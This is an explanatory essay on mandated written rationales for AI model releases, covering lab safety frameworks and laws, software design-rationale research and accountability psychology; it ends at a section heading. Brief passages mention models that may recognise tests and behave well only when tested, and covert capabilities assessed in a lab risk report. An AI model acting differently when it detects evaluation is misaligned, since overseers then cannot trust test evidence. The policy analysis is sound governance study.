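# Do Mandated Written Rationales Improve AI Deployment Decisions?

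## What is a mandated written rationale, and what must AI labs write?

A written rationale is a document explaining why someone made a decision, what evidence they used, and which alternatives they rejected. Many institutions require one. US courts expect federal agencies to explain their rules, operators of British nuclear plants must argue in writing that the plant is safe, and some software teams keep a short file of reasons for each design choice. The companies that build the most capable AI models have a similar duty, which came first from their own policies and now comes partly from law. Around the time they release a model, they must write down why they judge it safe enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis from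 the research organisation GovAI.

Whether the duty helps is less clear. A release can be worth a lot of money, and a company that has already decided to go ahead can have someone write the reasons afterward.

### What a rationale adds to the other paperwork

A lab about to release a model already has many records, but most of them are not rationales. Test results give scores, such as how often the model found a way to exploit a software flaw. Model documentation describes the product, usually in a system card that the lab publishes with the model to report its tests and safeguards. Logs record events, such as who ran which training job, who approved it, and when. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems. A complete set of these records would let an investigator reconstruct a release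 almost to the minute, but it might not explain why the person who approved the release thought the risk was worth taking.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic concludes that the alignment risk (the danger that a model acts against its makers' intentions) is low, up from its earlier rating of very low. Anthropic explains that it is more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and refers readers to a longer document for the discussion.

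That longer document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, is a much fuller example. Anthropic makes eight numbered claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings alone, several with supporting claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence. This is close to what engineers call a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike a table of scores, it lets a reader reject one claim, keep the others, and work out how much of the conclusion still holds.

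### Three meanings of "post hoc"

Critics of mandated reasons often dismiss them as post hoc, Latin for "after this". The phrase covers three situations that differ a good deal.

Suppose a lab's leaders decide on a Monday to release a model, and on Friday a safety researcher who was in the meeting writes up the reasons. The researcher may remember the reasoning as neater than it was, but the document can still be accurate.

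Now suppose the leaders had privately decided on the release a month earlier, because a competitor was about to launch, and the researcher spent that month writing an argument whose conclusion everyone already knew. The document would still be dated before Monday's meeting, so it would satisfy a rule that only required the rationale to be written first.

A release might go wrong a year later, and a lawyer or spokesperson might defend it with reasons that nobody raised when the lab decided to release the model.

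Post hoc justification means reasons composed to support a conclusion already reached, whether the author writes them before or after the announcement. The term describes the researcher's month of work and usually the lawyer's defence. It does not describe the Friday memo if the memo faithfully reports what persuaded the leaders on Monday.

A contemporaneous rationale, meaning the reasons the deciders recorded when they decided, is a good defence against a justification that a lawyer writes later, because an investigator can compare the two. It does little when the conclusion was fixed in advance. In that case the date is genuine and the test results probably are too, but no result would have changed the outcome, and outsiders can rarely see that. AI labs can face pressure to reach a particular conclusion. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own argument that its earlier policy created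 perverse incentives, because declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a motive not to declare it.

### Two claims for the duty

Supporters claim that the duty to write a rationale improves the decision. An author may find a flaw in the argument while writing it, or a colleague may object to the draft, leading the lab to delay the release or add a safeguard. Supporters also claim that the document helps regulators, courts, outside reviewers and the lab's own staff check the lab later.

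Either claim can be true without the other. A lab's staff could write a frank memo before each release, argue over it, sometimes change their minds, and never show it to anyone outside. The lab's decisions would improve, but outsiders would learn nothing. The researcher who writes toward a fixed conclusion, by contrast, changes no decision. But that researcher may claim that the model cannot break into a defended network without human help, and eight months later an outside tester can show that it could. Even an author who argues insincerely commits to claims that others can check, provided the claims are specific and someone outside the lab can read them.

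Timing also matters differently for the claim that written rationales improve decisions and the claim that they help oversight. A rationale written after a decision cannot improve that decision, although knowing beforehand that someone would have to write one might have. For oversight, a late rationale is often nearly as useful as a prompt one, as long as its author still remembers and reports the real reasons. The two goals may also conflict, since an author who expects hostile readers has a motive to leave out doubts. So evidence that reviewers caught errors in a published rationale does not establish that writing it made anyone more careful.

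### How a frontier model reaches release

A frontier model is one near the limit of what current AI can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. It treats deciding whether a risk is acceptable as part of evaluation. AI labs go through similar stages, which overlap and repeat.

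Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model first goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance to signal that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. If doubt remains, OpenAI can commission deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better tools and techniques may later reveal more.

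Then someone has to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the lab's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, adds that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. A written rationale can add to the test results because scores alone don't settle the question, and someone has to argue for a conclusion. OpenAI made such an argument in *Path to Astra* when it placed its model Astra at the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

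The lab chooses safeguards based on the judgment. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, scan conversations for misuse, check who its customers are, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. A lab can also release the same model several times with different safeguards. Anthropic released one new model both as Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra blocks on biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some blocks lifted for a small number of trusted partners. A rationale therefore has to justify a model together with its safeguards and a particular set of users.

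The final step is sign-off. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Google DeepMind's equivalent policy is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, it bars broad deployment of a model until a designated internal body has approved a documented safety case. A company can also decide to delay release at this stage. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had halted general release of new advanced models.

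Public release is seldom a model's first use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A lab's engineers may use a model that outsiders don't know about, and a duty to write a rationale only at public launch would not cover the decision to let them.

### Who must write what

Three laws supplement the company policies. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and their makers can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet binding as of December 2026.

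| Source of the duty | What the company writes | When | Who approves | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (voluntary) | Risk Report: threats, evidence, safeguards, remaining risk, and whether benefits justify it | Every 3 to 6 months, not per release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Public, with redactions; board and Trust; at least 200 staff in full |
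| Anthropic: same policy (voluntary) | Analysis of one model's risks | On public deployment of a significantly more capable model; within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risk | No separate procedure; the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployments | Public |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report where a threshold calls for one; the advisory group's recommendation and reasons; a public account of the reasoning | Before a covered deployment; public account for major ones | Chief executive or delegate; the board may reverse | Advisory group and leadership; staff may request a summary; public, with redactions |
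| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (voluntary), as ConductAtlas summarises it | Safety case | Before broad deployment | Designated internal governance body | That body |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary to sign; the AI Act behind it is binding) | Safety and Security Model Report, with reasons for proceeding | When the model goes on the EU market, with later updates | The company, through its own governance | The EU's AI Office |
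| California SB 53 (binding) | Transparency report; summaries of risk from internal use | At or before release; about every three months for internal use | The company | Public; a state emergency office for internal use |
| New York RAISE Act (binding from 2027) | Published safety protocols; incident reports | Incident reports within 72 hours | The company | Public; the state |

Anthropic's timetable matters most for the question of whether written reasons are post hoc. A Risk Report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the week after goes out with a system card, and the full argument may follow months later, unless the model is so much more capable than its predecessors that it needs its own analysis immediately. Anthropic defends the slower schedule on the grounds that it allows Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards. That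 seems a fair trade for overseers, who can wait, but it is a worse one for the release decision, because most of the formal reasoning is not timed to releases.

When Anthropic starts using a model internally between reports, and the model is risky enough to fall within the next report's scope, that report must explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable in light of later information. By design, Anthropic writes this explanation after the decision. It could be more candid and useful than a prediction, but its value depends on whether staff wrote down their reasons at the time. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes its review process before internal deployment, but its policy does not expressly require staff to record their reasons for each decision when they make it.

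Anthropic's own policy requires its report to identify risks and explain "whether, and if so why" the company believes that the benefits justify them. If Anthropic judges that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, and defends going ahead partly because its own models add little to the danger from everyone else's, it must also describe its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) cannot approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the board, must also approve it.

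Anthropic must have outsiders read the full report only if the Trust asks, or if the report covers a model that has passed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic can also do this voluntarily, as it did with the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers part of that report.

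Under its framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and to publishing its reasoning for major deployments. But the group only makes recommendations, and leadership may reject them or decide without the group's participation. The framework does not expressly require the chief executive to record why he departed from a recommendation, which is the case where an overseer would most want to read the reasons. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it will revise the framework, so this may change.

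Google DeepMind's duty applies at thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version adds lower, tracked levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level.

All three policies are voluntary, in that each company wrote its own and can rewrite it. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy voluntary on the page that lists version 3.4 as current. However, SB 53 obliges a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded with a second document. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. Williams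 and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. The two kinds of document cover different harms. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

Of the legal duties, the European one comes closest to requiring a true rationale. A company that signs the Code must give a detailed justification for accepting the risk, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it reached the decision to proceed. OpenAI has adopted the first two requirements almost word for word. The failure conditions are the valuable part because they give later readers something definite to watch for. OpenAI commits itself to updating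 the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for instance by further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also checks every six months whether an update is due. A company can decline to sign the Code, but it must then satisfy the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk in some other way.

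SB 53 requires less explanation. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Its framework must also describe how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy. A company could meet both requirements without explaining why it deployed a particular model. In practice the difference may be smaller, since Williams and Freund find that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what both California's quarterly summaries and the European reports require. New York's law, once in force, will also mainly require disclosure of safety protocols and incidents.

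The element of a full rationale that company policies cover least is the last one, rejected alternatives. Neither Anthropic's list of required contents nor OpenAI's includes options the company considered and turned down, such as waiting three months or releasing to fewer customers. OpenAI's advisory group may propose different deployment conditions if it finds the safeguards insufficient, and its records would then include those proposals. If the group is satisfied, nobody has to explain in writing why a smaller release would not have been enough.

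## What does recording design reasons cost software teams, and who uses the records?

Since the 1970s, software engineers have tried to record their design rationale, meaning the options they rejected and their reasons for the one they chose. Their experience is a fairly easy test of written reasons, because the reader is usually a colleague who wants help, and few people outside a team care about choices such as which database it uses. Most of the teams studied also wrote voluntarily or at a researcher's request. The findings are therefore better evidence of how much work the writing takes, and what readers get from it, than of how people behave under a legal duty. Psychologists have studied more directly whether writing down reasons leads to better choices.

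### One decision in three notations

Suppose a small team runs a website where patients book clinic appointments. Patients keep forgetting to turn up, so the team has to decide how the site should remind them.

Horst Rittel, a design theorist, would have had the team lay out the decision as an argument. His issue-based information system, or IBIS, has three kinds of entry. An issue is a question, here how the site should remind patients. A position is a possible answer, such as text messages or email. An argument supports or opposes a position. The team could argue for texts because nearly every patient has a phone that receives them, and against texts because each one costs money. Rittel devised the system for public planning, where people who describe a problem differently tend to reach different solutions and have no clear way to tell when they have finished. Horner and Atwood, in *Design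 Rationale*, a 2006 conference paper, conclude that a rationale for problems like these is mainly useful for communication, because people with different goals can set out their disagreement in a common form.

Allan MacLean and colleagues introduced QOC, short for questions, options and criteria, in 1991. The clinic's team would list text messages, email and phone calls as options, choose criteria such as cost and the share of patients reached, and mark how each option does on each criterion. A note-taker can write IBIS entries while people argue, but designers usually draw a QOC diagram afterwards to set out their choices in an orderly way, and it may include an option that nobody mentioned in the meeting. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of design rationale* (1997) cites a 1995 result that students who tried the notation liked it for organising and documenting their work but found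 it less useful for communication and reflection.

Teams that record decisions today mostly use something plainer. Michael Nygard, a software architect, popularised the architecture decision record in 2011. It is a short text file, usually stored with the code, that covers a single decision. The clinic's might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | 7. Send appointment reminders by text message |
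| Status | Accepted |
| Context | Patients miss about one appointment in ten. A third of them have never given the clinic an email address. |
| Decision | The site will send one text message the day before each appointment. |
| Options rejected | Email: free, but a third of patients would get nothing. Calls from reception: would reach almost everyone, but would take two hours of staff time a day. |
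| Consequences | The clinic pays for every message. Reminders stop if the outside company that delivers them has a fault. |

Two years later, someone who wants to cut the clinic's phone bill can see why the team rejected email. They can also check whether a third of patients still have no email address on file, and reconsider the decision if those patients now have one. If the team then switches to email, it writes a new record and marks this one "superseded" but does not delete it.

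Nygard's original format has no separate place for rejected options, though some later templates do. A record can follow his format without explaining much. *Context Matters* (Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar, 2026) includes a sample record in which a team chooses Jest, an automated testing tool. The context lists Jest's strengths, and the consequences are that the team will write all its tests in Jest and can use its built-in features. The record mentions no competing tools or drawbacks.

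*Record Sufficiency* (2026) compares all three notations and finds that none has a place for who had the authority to make the decision, how far it extends, what it leaves unproven, or how someone could challenge it. A software team can manage without these entries because it can usually revisit its own choice. They matter much more at an AI lab, where an advisory group may recommend one thing and the chief executive decide another.

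### Did anyone benefit from the records?

There is less good evidence than the amount of research suggests. In *Design rationale*, Burge (2008) reviewed more than thirty years of work and concluded that many, if not most, of the projects had little or no empirical evaluation.

The most encouraging early result is from a field trial at NCR, a company that made computers and cash registers. Jeff Conklin and KC Burgess-Yakemovic worked with a software team that recorded its issues, positions and arguments as indented text while building a commercial product. When people later moved the text into a graphical tool, they noticed errors in the design. Conklin and Burgess-Yakemovic estimated that catching these errors early saved three to six times what it had cost to keep the notes. The trial covered one team with no comparison group, and Conklin had helped create the graphical tool. It is also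 unusual because the people who wrote the notes benefited from them during the same project.

Records more often have to serve someone who arrives later. In 1996, Laurent Karsenty studied designers who had to evaluate a nine-month-old software project. Horner and Atwood report that questions about the reasons for the design were by far the most frequent in the evaluation meetings, and that the designers could find answers to only 41% of them in the documents. Sometimes the original team had not written down the question, option or criterion the reader wanted. In other cases the notation was inadequate or the reader did not understand the entry.

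Designers found answers to 41% of their questions in the documents, so more than half went unanswered even though someone had recorded the reasons. But each answer they found saved them from having to track down a former colleague, and the number of questions shows that designers wanted to know the reasons.

Lars Bratthall, Enrico Johansson and Björn Regnell found a clearer benefit in a controlled experiment. They asked people to predict which parts of a system a proposed change would affect, with and without a written rationale. *Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation* (Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten, 2008) reports that access to the rationale clearly improved effectiveness and efficiency. The result is compatible with Karsenty's, since an experimenter can make sure that a rationale exists and covers the right system, while Karsenty's designers had to use what a real project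 had left them. Together, the studies suggest that a good rationale helps the reader a good deal, but that ordinary projects often fail to produce one.

Teams might be able to keep shorter records. In *The value of design rationale information*, Falessi, Briand and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments with 75 master's students to find out which items people need for which tasks. The value of an item, such as an assumption or a related requirement, depended on the kind of item and the reader's task. If a team documented only the items readers had needed at least half the time, its records would contain about half as many items as full records.

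Students in an experiment have a defined task, however, while a designer has to guess what a stranger will want to know in three years. Designers who cannot guess tend either to write everything down, which makes the record slow to write and read, or to write very little. A regulator can partly solve this problem for an AI lab because it knows roughly what it will ask after an incident and can name those items in advance. Under the European Code of Practice, for example, companies are asked for the conditions under which their justification would fail.

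### Writers pay and later readers benefit

Teams that want good records often lack them. To find out why, Horner and Atwood look for obstacles between the designer who has a reason and the later reader who needs it.

Some limits of recorded reasons are cognitive. People cannot consider every option, so even a perfect account of their thinking omits the options they missed. A memo about a model's dangers likewise omits any danger its writers did not think of.

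The largest group concerns capture, the step of writing the reasoning down. Horner and Atwood treat some omissions as accidental. Designers settle many matters in informal conversation without taking notes, and if they write later, they may forget what they weighed. Skilled people also know things they cannot easily put into words, and someone who disagrees with a plan may stay quiet. Horner and Atwood also list deliberate omissions. A designer with a deadline records only what seems most important. Others want to keep hard-won knowledge to themselves, fear that colleagues will use the notes against them, or don't want anyone to examine the decision afterwards.

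Free text is quick to write but hard to search, and the structured forms that make searching easy interrupt the writer. The reasons that seem relevant when a designer makes a choice may also not be the ones a reader needs later. Even a reader who finds the right entry may not be able to tell whether an old reason applies to a new case, because design problems differ.

Much of this comes from a mismatch between who does the work and who benefits, an idea Horner and Atwood take from Jonathan Grudin's research on software for groups. The designer does the work at the busiest point in the project, and the reader benefits later, often after the designer has left for another job. Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten found that when they urged people to document their reasons at the proper time, the likely reply was "We already have a lot of problems!" Horner and Atwood warn that making the writer's job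 easier may only shift the burden to the reader, who gets a record too thin or inaccurate to use.

Falessi and colleagues suggested that teams decide case by case, with a simple formula for each way in which someone might use a record:

return = probability that the use occurs × benefit ÷ cost

Suppose a record takes an hour to write and would save a newcomer eight hours, but there is only a one in twenty chance that any newcomer will need it. On average, the team saves 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, for the hour it spends. At the same odds, an hour spent on a record that would save accident investigators 200 hours saves ten hours on average. By this reasoning, it can be sensible for a team to skip most design records and for a society to require them for a few decisions with very large consequences. A company may not write those records unprompted, since much of the benefit goes to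 people outside it.

### What practitioners leave out

Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues (2008) surveyed software designers for *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale*. They sent or prompted 547 invitations, received 127 responses and kept 81, all from people with at least three years' experience. Respondents had worked in the industry for an average of 17 years.

About 85% of these respondents gave rationale one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale for its importance in justifying a design. Only 10% said that documenting it was not useful. The most common reason for not documenting it was a lack of time or budget, which 60.5% cited, while 42% cited a lack of standards.

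The respondents' answers about kinds of reasons matter more for AI labs. Tang and colleagues listed nine kinds of reason and asked how important each was, how often respondents used it when choosing a design, and how often they wrote it down. The table shows the share who chose one of the top two points on the scale.

| Kind of reason | Important | Used in choosing | Written down |
|---|---|---|---|
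| Constraints on the design | 87.6% | 87.6% | 82.7% |
| Benefits of the design | 90.1% | 85.3% | 69.1% |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | 64.2% | 64.2% | 49.4% |
| Certainty that the design would work | 85.2% | 85.2% | 46.9% |
| Weaknesses of the design | 61.7% | 55.6% | 35.8% |

Designers wrote down benefits about twice as often as weaknesses. The largest gap in the table between using a reason and recording it is for certainty. Most respondents asked themselves whether the design would work, but fewer than half usually recorded the answer. About 43% often documented the designs they had discarded, and 36% seldom or never did.

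Tang and colleagues suspected that designers tend to present good news, perhaps without noticing it, but could not test this. Designers may also fix a weakness after spotting it and see no need to mention it. A few respondents volunteered a more telling reason for leaving weaknesses out, which was fear of getting into a long cycle of design review, since a written doubt gives reviewers something to ask about.

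Tang and colleagues recruited for the survey through their own contacts, almost everyone who took part worked in Australasia or Asia, and people who care about rationale were probably more likely to respond. People also tend to overstate their good habits. About 63% of respondents claimed to document their rationale completely, which is hard to reconcile with their answers about weaknesses and certainty. The true figures may well be lower.

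Newer studies suggest that the problems have lasted. In *An Explanation of Software Architecture Explanations* (2025), participants said they wanted the reasons behind designs, and six described outdated or inconsistent documentation. Practitioners interviewed for Kleebaum's Heidelberg doctoral dissertation, *Continuous Rationale Management*, found that documenting decisions intruded on their work, that the notes ended up scattered, and that many went out of date. Kleebaum responded with software that gathers reasons from the tools developers already use and nudges them to fill gaps. Six industrial projects tried it, and she reports that it was feasible, effective, and accepted by users.

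### What open-source projects keep

Georg Buchgeher and colleagues searched open-source projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for files that looked like decision records, then checked the results by hand. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), they found 921 repositories (project folders) with at least one record. Gupta and colleagues add that about half of these repositories contained fewer than five, which suggests that many teams tried the practice and dropped it.

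Gupta and colleagues then cleaned this collection, removing blank templates and repositories whose records had gaps in their sequence. They kept more than 4,500 records from 750 repositories, an average of six per repository. Fewer than 2% of the repositories had more than 25 records. A small project may make only six big decisions, so a short list does not always mean neglect, but a long-lived system with four records has almost certainly left some decisions unrecorded.

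Reasons for individual code changes are even less well documented than reasons for architectural decisions. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) gathered all the public material on 63 code changes from five popular Java projects: the messages describing the changes, bug reports, review comments and notes in the code. Two people labelled the sentences that gave a reason. The work took about 83 hours, which gives some idea of how long it takes to reconstruct reasons when nobody has written a proper record.

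They found the goal of the change in 61 of the 63 cases, the need for it in 34, and alternatives in nine. Evidence that the change worked and information about its side effects appeared in two cases each. In one example, the developer's message on a change was only that the project was dropping support for a certain network feature. The reason was in two bug reports, where developers discussed a flaw that could crash the program and how they might work around it.

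Developers recorded rejected options for nine of the 63 changes, but they didn't necessarily omit any from the other 54, because many small changes have no serious alternative. They may also have discussed some options in chat channels that Sun and colleagues could not see. Developers nearly always recorded the goal of a change, but for nearly half of the changes they did not explicitly state why it was needed. Those omissions are harder to explain, because every change presumably has a need.

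AI agents might change whether design records are worth the effort. Many programmers now work with agents that read a project's files before changing its code. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) advises researchers to keep a running log of decisions for these agents, and calls it the rarest such file in research software and the most valuable for agent work. Neither code nor tests can show an agent why someone chose one approach over another. This is practical advice, not a measured result. If it is right, designers who record their reasons may soon get better work from an agent, and would no longer be writing purely for their successors. An outdated record could also do more harm, since an agent may follow it without asking. *Lore* (2026) proposes attaching the reasons to each code change, because separate decision files routinely go out of date.

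### Faking a rational process

Designers who won't write down their reasons as they go should perhaps write a clean version afterwards. David Parnas and Paul Clements recommended something close to this in a 1986 article, *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*.

Parnas and Clements began by admitting that nobody designs software by deriving each step from the requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Designers discover important facts only when they start building, they make mistakes, and they often start with a favourite idea or old code they hope to reuse. Parnas and Clements still advised teams to aim for the ideal process and to produce the documents that process would have produced, correcting them as the design changed. They compared this with mathematics, where people publish a polished proof and leave out the muddle that led to it. Retracing the designers'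 missteps does little to help a reader understand a program.

Parnas and Clements told designers to record the alternatives they had considered and why they rejected them, so "fake" is too strong a word for their advice. The tidied version leaves out the order in which people discovered things, but it is supposed to keep the dead ends and the case against the chosen design.

The argument mostly holds up for a colleague who maintains the system. If the clinic's team had picked text messages because its lead programmer had used the delivery company before, and had worked out the point about missing email addresses only when writing the record, the record would be a post hoc justification. The point would still be true and would still help the next person. Bratthall's participants needed a rationale that was accurate about the system, and it hardly mattered whether it also described the meeting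 accurately.

Design records can leave out the real reason for a choice. Research cited in *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) shows that inexperienced engineers very often pick a technology because they have used it before, without exploring others. Few people would put that in a formal document, but a maintainer who knew it might reopen the question much sooner.

The comparison with mathematics is also limited, because a reader can check every step of a proof, however its author came to it. Outsiders can also check some claims in an AI lab's rationale, such as a test score that someone else could reproduce. But other claims rest on judgment, such as whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. An outsider who cannot repeat that judgment needs to know how the lab reached it, and a reconstruction leaves that out even when every sentence in it is true.

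Parnas and Clements also required the clean version to include the rejected alternatives. Judging by Tang's survey and the Java projects, that is among the parts people are least likely to write. So faking a rational process works well for readers who want to use a design and can test it themselves, provided the writers include the rejected alternatives, which they often don't. It works much less well for readers who want to judge the decision.

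### When a language model writes the reasons

Language models have made records easy to produce, which removes much of the effort that Tang's respondents complained about. Researchers have used the models both to find reasons that people have already written down and to compose reasons for a decision given only a description of it.

Sun and colleagues built a tool that takes a code change and the public discussion around it, picks out sentences that express the goal, the need or the alternatives, and summarises them. It cannot recover reasons that nobody wrote down. The tool found 93.2% of the sentences that human labellers had marked (its recall), but about half of the sentences it picked were not reasons (its precision was 51.4%). Human raters still judged the summaries accurate, and twelve Java programmers found them useful for understanding unfamiliar changes.

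Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, tested how well language models can supply the reasons for a decision. They collected 100 architecture problems from programmers' forums, each with the decision people had reached, and asked five models to give the reasons for it. Compared with the reasons human experts had given, the models' recall was between 0.63 and 0.72 and their precision about 0.27, meaning that nearly three quarters of the models' arguments were not among the experts' reasons.

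Zhou and colleagues judged 64% to 69% of those extra arguments helpful and 2% to 3% potentially misleading. The models were GPT-4 and others of its generation or earlier, and today's would probably make fewer mistakes. But greater capability alone doesn't give a model access to a team's actual reasons. It makes the model better at producing good arguments for whatever the team chose. Those arguments may be useful to a maintainer, but someone trying to find out why a company acted would be reading a post hoc justification that looks exactly like a record of the actual reasons.

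Gupta and colleagues asked models to write decision records from their titles alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote records averaging 1,123 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 527 for the human originals. When the researchers also gave it the project's three previous records, the average fell to 680 and the text became more like the originals. Its score on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.019 to 0.087, which is still very low. Providing the project's whole history helped no more than providing the last three to five records.

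Gupta and colleagues caution that resemblance to the original is not the same as quality, since many human records point to a wiki page or assume inside knowledge. Some of the models' versions may be more helpful to a newcomer. It is still odd to ask a model for the reasons behind a decision when it is given only the decision. The models produced fluent reasons every time, and a company with missing records could use them to fill the gaps in the same way.

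Da Silva and Gama's system in *GADR* avoids this by working from the transcript of a design meeting. It extracts the decisions, checks its own list and drafts a record for each. They tried it on five real meetings, four among student teams and one among senior researchers. The system covered about 18 of the 23 decisions that four experienced architects separately picked out of the transcripts, and the students found the drafts clear and useful. This looks like the best answer so far to the capture problem, because the team does almost no extra work and nobody relies on memory.

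The system's mistakes were worrying, though. It sometimes recorded tentative talk as an "accepted" decision. It also looked up similar records from other projects to add detail to its drafts, and in one case it wrote that a student game had to support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Those figures came from an unrelated project and nobody had mentioned them in the meeting, but a reader would have taken them for the most precise part of the document.

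*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports on a focus group of software architects who already had AI write their decision records but insisted that the reasoning behind the decisions needs human judgment. AI labs face the same choice about what to leave to AI with much larger documents, including AI-drafted safety arguments. Da Silva and Gama could trace the false figures to their source only because they still had the transcript to compare with the draft. Someone with only the finished record could not have known the figures were false.

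## Do people decide better when they must write down their reasons?

Psychologists study this question as part of research on accountability, meaning the expectation that you may have to justify your beliefs or actions to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of experiments and found that accountability can reduce bias, make no difference, or make bias worse. The result depends largely on when people learn that they will have to explain themselves and whether they know what their audience wants to hear.

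### Explaining yourself before and after a choice

In 1989, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked students for their opinions on controversial political issues. Some students answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their answers to a liberal, to a conservative, or to someone whose politics they did not know. Some wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and others did so afterwards.

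Students who had not yet given an opinion and expected an audience of unknown views thought in more complex ways, seeing merit on both sides and trying to weigh competing considerations. Students who knew their audience's politics tended to shift their opinions towards the audience's. Those who had already given an opinion and then had to account for it became defensive, producing reasons why they were right and critics were wrong.

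People who must explain a decision to someone whose views they don't know have to prepare for objections from any direction, which is much like looking for their own mistakes. When they know the listener's views, it is easier to agree. Once they have committed to a decision, changing their minds means admitting an error, so they put their effort into defending it. Accountability can therefore make people work harder without making them more willing to admit they are wrong.

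The effect of writing down reasons depends on when people commit themselves, which may be long before they announce anything. A lab researcher writing to support a conclusion the leaders have already reached is in the same position as the students who had already given their opinions.

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that self-critical thinking is also more likely when the audience cares about accuracy, is reasonably well informed, and has a legitimate reason to ask. Even then, extra thought mainly corrects mistakes caused by too little effort, and it can make other mistakes worse. In another 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from a useful fact, such as weekly hours of study, sometimes mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details made everyone's predictions less extreme, and this effect was stronger in people who expected to justify their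 answers. They were trying to use everything they had been given. People writing a long risk assessment could make the same mistake if they let many weakly relevant tests dilute one alarming result.

Researchers also distinguish accountability for process from accountability for outcome. A surgeon might have to explain how she decided to operate, or might answer only for whether the patient recovered. Outcomes depend partly on luck, and people who fear blame for a bad outcome may cling to a failing plan, hoping to rescue it. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people were less inclined to keep putting money into a disappointing product when they expected others to judge how they had decided rather than how the investment turned out.

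*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, covers the experimental evidence for judging people on process and points out blind spots in that research. In practice, people can follow every step of an approved process without thinking, and a reviewer who checks only the steps will not notice. Judging outcomes would catch some of this, but it works poorly for rare disasters, because a lab could reason badly about ten releases in a row without any of them causing harm. A mandated rationale is mostly a form of process accountability, so it can reveal bad reasoning even when no harm follows, but people can also write one without thinking.

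### Doctors who had to type a reason

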